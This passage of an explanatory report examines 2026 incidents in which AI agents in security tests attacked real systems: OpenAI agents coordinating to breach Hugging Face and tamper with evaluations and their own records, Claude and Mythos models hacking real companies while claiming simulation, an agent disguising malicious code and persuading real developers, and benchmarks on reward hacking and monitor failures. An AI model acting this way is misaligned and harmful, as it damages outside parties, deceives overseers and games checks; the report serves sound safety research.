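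OpenAI's own version of the grader did not include the judge and only checked for the correct flag. An agent that had found the flag could have received a perfect score by submitting it. Some agents were instead still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the flag, and OpenAI reports that this did not improve their scores.

The agents reasonably expected a check that did not exist, since they had good evidence for it. Rather than give up or report that a task was impossible, they devoted much of their activity on the board to making an improperly obtained flag look legitimate, including attempts to tamper with the evaluation and with their own records. If they had known how OpenAI's grader worked, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. They would still have cheated, but Hugging Face might not have been affected.

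The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to fool the judge. Agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, or even the scoring software, that would show how the judge worked. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
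|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they caution that the two reasons were often hard to separate.

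OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, explaining the agents' behaviour mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding answers online. Both motives were clearly present, but they may have mattered at different times. On July 8, agents asked one another for public material related to their evaluations. By July 11, many already had the flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so information about the judge would have been more useful to them than an answer key.

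Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers thought other agents' logs might contain something new, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". Some believed Hugging Face might host the programs they had to exploit. One of the board's main coordinators had other agents look for a connection, and they found none.

Agents also did things that could only benefit others. Some put their own tasks at risk, or ended their runs early, so that the group could learn more about the scoring. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent hesitated to give up a large remaining budget, but others urged it on, and it agreed, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero.

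### Agents that held back

METR found one agent that refused to take part in the attack. This agent noticed that another had apparently uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, concluded that this was malicious, and decided to avoid it.

Other agents took part but limited what they would do. One had access to a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It decided against both because of the ethical risk but kept using stolen credentials. Another discovered that it could send email from the compromised application on Modal and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agent that had asked seems to have dropped the plan.

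These were exceptions. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. About 1,200 agents used the board during the period that METR studied and about 700 joined the attack, but the other 500 did not all refuse. Some had stopped running before it started. (OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never appeared on the board.)

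No agent is known to have alerted a human. METR searched and found between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report but did not look for one. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted this to the message board.

### How far the outside investigation can confirm OpenAI's account

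The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and identified the likely author of six more. The check was necessary because an earlier set of about 285 transcripts had covered only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI provided the fuller set after METR pointed out the gap.

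The figure of 1,200 agents on the board is fairly reliable, since it comes largely from a simple text search. The figure of 700 agents in the attack is less certain because it relies on an AI model to classify long transcripts. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the research model for nearly all the rest. Sol's part was still not trivial, since OpenAI reports that one Sol agent reproduced an exploit on another Hugging Face worker and another copied private data into a public dataset.

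The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied to the investigators, but could not rule it out. The reliance on Sol is a particular problem for the findings about motives and refusals, which depend on interpreting an agent's reasoning.

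OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The agreed period of study ran from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The investigators could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

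OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

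As a result, some parts of the story are better supported than others. Hugging Face detected the break-in independently, and METR read the transcripts of most of the agents behind it. For the events of May and July 19, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike help validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

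Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot". But OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, a claim the investigators were not allowed to examine. An attack on this scale may well have needed an unusual combination of conditions, but OpenAI's timeline suggests that the first steps did not. Agents had set up a message board and reached the internet in May, and they did both again within a few days after the rebuild in July.

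## Whether the agent knows it is crossing a limit

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a judge to reject their flags, so they had some idea that they were breaking the rules. In other 2026 incidents, agents broke into real companies' systems that they described in their reasoning as part of an exercise. It is much harder to tell what those agents knew, and the answer affects what would stop another agent from doing the same.

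### Four states

An agent that crosses a limit may not know the limit exists. It may know about the limit but misread the situation and wrongly think the limit doesn't apply. It may suspect the limit applies and continue without checking. Or it may know the limit applies and continue anyway.

A house-sitter who drives the car against the owners' wishes could be in any of these states. One sitter might not know the rule because they never saw the note forbidding it. Another might misread the situation and mistake the car for a rental left for guests. A third might wonder whose car it is and drive off without phoning to ask. A fourth might read the note, recognise the car and take it anyway.

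Each state calls for a different remedy. The owners can give the note to the sitter who never saw it, and testers can likewise state the limit in an agent's prompt. The sitter who misidentified the car already accepts the rule, so repeating it wouldn't help, but accurate information about which car is which would. The sitter who wondered and drove off knew enough to call first, so the remedy is a habit of checking or stopping when in doubt, and an easy way to do so. None of these remedies would restrain a sitter who knows the rule and doesn't care. The owners would have to take the keys with them or find a different sitter, and a developer would need barriers, live monitoring, or training that changes what the agent is willing to do.

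If an agent knowingly crosses a limit and developers assume it is confused, they can waste effort clarifying its prompt while it carries on as before. Confusion and knowing violation can also overlap, because an agent may misread its situation precisely when the misreading lets it continue.

### Seven runs with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic reported that in six runs Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a seventh such run, from January.

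Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) groups the seven runs into four incidents. It also describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

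Irregular had built all the tasks involved. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, so the models could get online without breaking through a barrier. The models ran with their usual safety training but without the filters against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

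The sentence about internet access described the environment incorrectly and didn't forbid anything. A model that got online could infer either that the sentence was wrong or that the internet it saw was fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong.

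Claude Opus 4.7 made four of the runs, all against the real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, it described the company's website and users as real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach it from the exercise network. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted a user's account.

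Mythos 5 had to break into a different fictional company. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company's systems might install it. When it met the registry's bot protection, it noted that this seemed like the real internet. It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and went ahead. It got the package online more than 1,300 actions later, after trying, among other things, to find money for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all scanners run by security companies, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

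The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target, a practice machine, shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet and ran a long series of tests to check whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, took neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets, and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

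The run from January involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task with a command meant for that purpose, but the command didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated.

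### Rerunning the record with different evidence

Judging by what the models wrote, they misread the situation in most of these cases. Anthropic tested this by editing the evidence in a transcript and rerunning the model from that point many times, a method called resampling. A model that attacks only because it thinks the target is fake should stop when it sees good evidence that the target is real.

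Opus 4.7 had never claimed that its target was fake, and in its reruns only notices that access was not allowed made much difference. Its mistake was about permission, which it seems to have rarely considered. It questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that the authorisation did not cover one.

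Opus 4.7 may also have been less sure than its actions suggest. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that this was a real company with no connection to the exercise. If that figure is close to its actual uncertainty, the model was closer to suspecting that it was crossing a limit than to making an honest mistake.

In reruns of Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted signs that the internet was real, just before the point where the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. The table gives the results of several other edits.

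| Model | Change to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's scope immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
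| Internal research model | None, starting where it had originally stopped | Stopped within 10 turns in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictitious | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Always stopped |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to end the task without penalty, at the point where the target went down | Always ended the task within four turns |

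Mythos 5 more likely suspected that it was crossing a limit than honestly misread the situation or knew for certain. Its doubts did not slow it down, but an unmistakable statement that the host was real did turn it away from its original route. At the points Anthropic tested, it never stopped without a reminder of the scope, and the effect of a reminder weakened within a few turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. If the effect is general, a rule at the top of a prompt may have little influence a thousand actions later.

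The internal research model's decision to stop looks much less reassuring after resampling. If it independently had a 5.5% chance of stopping every 10 turns, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 turns. But whatever led it to continue once could lead it to continue again, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model did take a way out when it had one, which suggests that some of the harm came from a task it could neither finish nor abandon.

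These experiments have limits. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems, and each rerun began with a record of the model's earlier behaviour, which sometimes included harmful actions. Language models also did most of the grading. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

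In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped on its own. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In its September assessment, it named the alignment issues as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

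The main reason for the change is that Anthropic had relied on what the models said they believed, and further tests gave it reason to doubt those statements. In one test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real about 1% of the time, described it as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and otherwise not addressed whether it was real.

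This comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies the question directly and nobody had asked the original. That could explain why the original didn't mention some of the evidence, but not why it so often called something a simulation when a copy would have called it real. The gap was smaller in a similar comparison for the internal research model, whose copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% for the original.

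Researchers also interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. The model appears to have suspected at first that it could affect real systems, then lost that suspicion even though evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating.

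When the model conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly a simulation. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged. Even 5% is a high risk with malicious software, because if the estimate were accurate, an agent that went ahead every time would attack a real target about once in every 20 such decisions.

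Properly isolating the test environment would not change how the models reason, so Anthropic has expanded a kind of training that includes impossible tasks and rewards the model only for accepting failure on them. Anthropic left early versions of this training out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version of the model with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

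### Replaying the situation from the start

Anthropic has added the misconfigured capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests, which lets it study other models from the start of a simulated incident instead of partway through another model's transcript. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5, and 12%, the lowest, for Claude Sonnet 5.

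These rates are probably higher than the models would show in a fixed environment, because an AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. They are also hard to interpret, because in every run with severe harm, the model's output correctly described something about the situation as fake. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model appeared to treat the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

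A simulation of this kind therefore can't fully distinguish a model that would stop if it met real people from one that would find a reason to think they were fake. It can still show that a model is willing to cause harm based on a guess. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to guess they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this reasoning to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as buying a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Here too, the model was right about the environment, but the same reasoning is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a real website from a mock one.

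### AISI's test on the live internet

The prompts in Anthropic's incidents contained a false statement that could have misled the models. In AISI's July 2026 tests, agents had open internet access by design, so a working connection was no reason to suspect a simulation. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs where agents acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

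Most of the actions came from the agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI's security team noticed on July 28 that data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and ended all the runs within an hour.

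The concealment does not prove that the agent knew it was doing something wrong, because an agent that thought it was attacking a fictional company's staff would also have hidden its intentions from them, as the exercise seemed to require. In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was real but thought the developers there were part of the test. Anthropic found the same combination in some of its simulated runs.

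In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later examined more directly whether the model knew it was crossing a limit, using simulated versions of the original test. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

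This is the strongest evidence in these cases, though not proof, that a model can know it is crossing a limit and continue anyway. A model that answers a direct question correctly may not have considered that question during the task. Opus 4.7 also gave the right answer once somebody asked who had authorised it. Prompting a model to consider the question before risky actions might help if it would otherwise fail to do so, but won't help if it already considers the question and disregards the answer.

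Newer models did better in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising a test. If they behave well only because they recognise the test, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

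### How much an agent's own words can show

All of this may rely too heavily on text that a model produced. A model's written reasoning may leave out whatever drove its behaviour, and its answers to questions may be merely plausible. Anthropic's results give this concern some support. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning, but in 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Rewording the questions also changed the answers.

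An oversight system that trusts a model's written reasoning can fail. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had identified it in its reasoning.

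When Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that a real upload would not be okay, it showed that it could connect the rule with what it was about to do, so its developers can rule out ignorance of the rule. Its later statements that everything was a simulation are much weaker evidence of what it believed, because they were convenient for a model that was trying to continue. An agent's failure to mention a limit is weak evidence that it was unaware of the limit, since models do not write down everything that affects their output.

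Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the description contained a sign that the environment was real. This would be consistent with the agent having doubts it did not express. But the tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic regards these results as only weak evidence.

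Resampling avoids some of these difficulties because it measures what the model does when the evidence changes. Researchers don't have to settle what it means for a model to hold a belief, a question on which Anthropic's staff disagreed. If an agent stops after a notice about permission but not after a notice that the target is real, developers have learned which information affects its behaviour, whatever reasons it gives.

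### METR's measure of overreach

METR considers whether an agent knew it was crossing a limit when rating how serious an incident is. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes two scales it used in a study of incidents at leading AI companies. The overreach scale measures how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. The deceptiveness scale measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence. METR found that agents routinely took overreaching or deceptive actions to complete hard tasks or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

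Separate scales are useful because an agent can go far outside its scope without hiding it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but the agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The word "knowingly" is harder to apply. Suppose two agents upload the same malicious package, and one admits that the registry is real while the other convinces itself that it's a simulation. If raters accept what the agents say, the second agent gets the lower score for overreach, even though it did the same damage and its reasoning may be harder to correct. Raters could avoid this by recording how far an agent went separately from what it appeared to know. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

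METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement, announced in September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review by three METR researchers, is not part of that investigation and drew only on the company's internal risk report from August. Outsiders can currently check Anthropic's interpretation against only one of the seven transcripts, the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic has made public.

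## How often agents take unintended routes, and what makes it more likely

Anthropic's first search for break-ins at real organisations found six in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. When AISI looked for any attempt to cheat on its security tasks, it found one in roughly every ten runs. The two figures are compatible because cheating includes acts that aren't break-ins, such as searching the web for a flag. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted, in which runs, and how much they were likely to miss.

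### Five models on AISI's security tasks

AISI's July 2026 study tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic without prompting them to cheat. A language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and labelled anything outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI published the results as charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

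With 475 independent runs, chance could move GPT-5.4's figure by about three percentage points either way, so its lead over the other two OpenAI models may not be real. Its lead over Mythos Preview probably is real, if AISI ran the two about equally often.

AISI treats all these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases, but this holds only if the monitor missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cases people had already found. The rates include failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated those scores.

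The models' own accounts would have been a poor substitute for the monitor. When AISI asked them about prohibited or suspicious actions, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often described the action accurately but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much reasoning it writes from one action to the next. In 40% of Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action.

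### Counting successes instead of attempts

Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past logs for runs in which agents succeeded by cheating. Besides the 4.8% on CVE-Bench and 0.3% on Cybench, they report low rates on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Agents succeeded by looking up or installing a later version of the code in 0.1% of logs, and by disabling checks in 0.2%. These figures are also lower bounds, and it is unclear from the wording whether they are percentages of all logs or only of the successful ones.

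*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, that produced a very different number. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

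Frequent cheating can make a capability score almost useless. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

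| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Excluding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the 11,400-hour figure is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead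 of other leading models.

METR has seen the same problem with other models. In some runs that appeared to succeed on its longest tasks, the model had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way.

### Why these rates do not form a ranking

The table sets out what each group counted.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | Break-ins at real organisations | Security test runs | 0.004% |
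| Hamin and Edelman | Successes due to cheating | Logs, perhaps only successful ones | 0.1% to 4.8% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat | All of a model's runs on security tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Cursor, as described by Rogero | Successes that retrieved a known fix | Successful runs | 63% |

The choice of denominator alone can change a cheating rate several times over. Suppose an agent tries to cheat in 20 of 100 runs and succeeds at the task in 25, 10 of them by cheating. One could truthfully report its cheating rate as 20% (of runs, counting every attempt), 10% (of runs, counting only cheating that worked) or 40% (of successful runs).

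The groups also define cheating differently, and their tasks gave agents different opportunities and reasons to cheat. An agent can't copy a fix from the web without internet access, and it has little reason to if it can easily write the fix itself. METR adds that the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often agents cheat.

Even the ranking of models changes from one test to another. Sol had the highest rate on METR's tasks but a lower rate than GPT-5.4 on AISI's. In *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini cheated far more often than o3. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), o3 cheated more often, at 11.8% against 8.4% for o4-mini. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable, because the tasks and the counting method stay the same.

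### Tasks with no honest solution

Such comparisons are also the best evidence about why agents take unintended routes, provided that the researchers changed only one thing. Much of what is known about the causes is only correlational, because it comes from comparing tasks, models or stages of training that differ in several ways at once.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July 2026. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

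METR also found that most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat through the package service had impossible tasks. But impossibility may not be the whole explanation, because an agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has more time to come across the board. Some of the 198 tasks may also be solvable but very hard.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written description of the task. They told agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed must have cheated, for example by editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on large software projects, but only 2.9% of a set based on short programming problems. Because both sets were impossible, the gap must come from other differences between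 the tasks or from the different scaffolds.

The benchmark can't measure how much making a task impossible increases cheating, because it can't distinguish honest passes from cheating on the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues also tested letting agents flag a faulty task for a human and end the run. On one set of impossible tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Much of the two OpenAI models' cheating evidently depended on having no accepted way to stop.

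Ivanov ran a simpler experiment, giving seven models a five-question quiz about invented facts. The options were A to D, but the program accepted only F. In the prompt, Ivanov told the models that they were under surveillance and forbade them to cheat. Each model took the quiz 25 times. o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in most, and o3 in four. The other models cheated rarely or never. Most attempts failed; only three of o4-mini's and two of o3's produced a perfect score. Ivanov acknowledges that the set-up looks like a test and that the models recognised it as one, so the rates may not carry over to real work.

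Thaman's benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of difficulty. It gives agents tasks such as searching logs or training a small model, in standard and hard versions that offer the same shortcuts. The hard versions have more data, decoys and tighter limits, and an honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The rate of cheating was higher on the hard versions for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although an increase that small in a single model could be chance. This is experimental evidence that harder work leads to more shortcuts, but the hard versions differ in several ways, so it doesn't show which kind of difficulty is responsible.

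An agent does not need a hopeless task to take a shortcut. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted optional shortcuts in data that agents had to model. In one task, each item belongs to a group, and the agent has to predict a value

y = β·x + b + noise,

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β is a fixed set of weights, and b is an offset that is the same for everything in the group but has nothing to do with x. An honest model learns β. But the same groups appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can also look up a group's past values and recover b. That improves the public score and is useless on new groups, which make up a second test that the agent never sees.

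The judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of 1,258 runs across three such tasks and seven models. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks that had an honest solution. The rate was 16.3% on the third, where the data was pure noise and the honest course was to report that there was nothing to find. In the first two tasks, the shortcut gave a better public score than any honest model could reach, which may explain why agents took it so often.

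In half of these runs, the prompt explicitly ruled out this kind of shortcut, and the rate was still 54.0%. That is the better figure for how often agents broke a stated rule. A critic could exclude the other half from the count, because those prompts asked for the best public score and did not warn against such shortcuts, so the agents arguably did as asked.

### Longer effort

OpenAI let its ExploitGym agents use different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its products allow. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board. Because OpenAI set the amounts, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the figures for unsolved tasks are, but OpenAI does not say whether it distributed the amounts evenly across tasks and models.

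An agent is more likely to try an unintended route in a longer run, even if its inclinations never change. With a constant 1% chance per hour, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10% in 10 hours and 26% in 30. The hourly chance may also rise as honest methods fail, which would be more worrying. OpenAI says agents turned to out-of-bounds methods more often over time, which suggests such a rise. Confirming it would require the rate for each hour of work, not just for each run.

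In a small experiment on persistence, Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure instead of submitting only once. The average cheating rate on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Honest performance on the original tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%, so developers would hesitate to give up repeated attempts.

Thaman joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps and found a sharp rise in cheating at the fifth. Agents could check their own work on the first four steps, but the grader marks the fifth against data they can't see. Length may therefore matter partly because longer tasks include steps that agents can't verify. The study had only five chains per model at each length, so exactly how cheating changes with length is uncertain.

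*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked at much larger jobs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent sees tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. *SpecBench* uses the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

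But an agent can show this gap without gaming the tests. If it honestly tries to build a database and fails to make the parts work together, it will also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. Some runs were clear exploits, including a supposed compiler that was really 2,900 lines of memorised test inputs, but others look more like ordinary bad engineering. The link between size and the gap is also only a correlation. A kernel differs from a parser in more than length, and size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

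### Reward in training

OpenAI's training reinforced unintended routes in some cases, rewarding agents for copying a hidden program and for altering a post's time. OpenAI's review also found that cheating rose over the training runs behind the July incident, mostly in the form of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

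Reward may have strengthened these habits, or agents may have found more routes because training made them more capable. Telling these explanations apart would require training the same model twice, once with the shortcuts removed.

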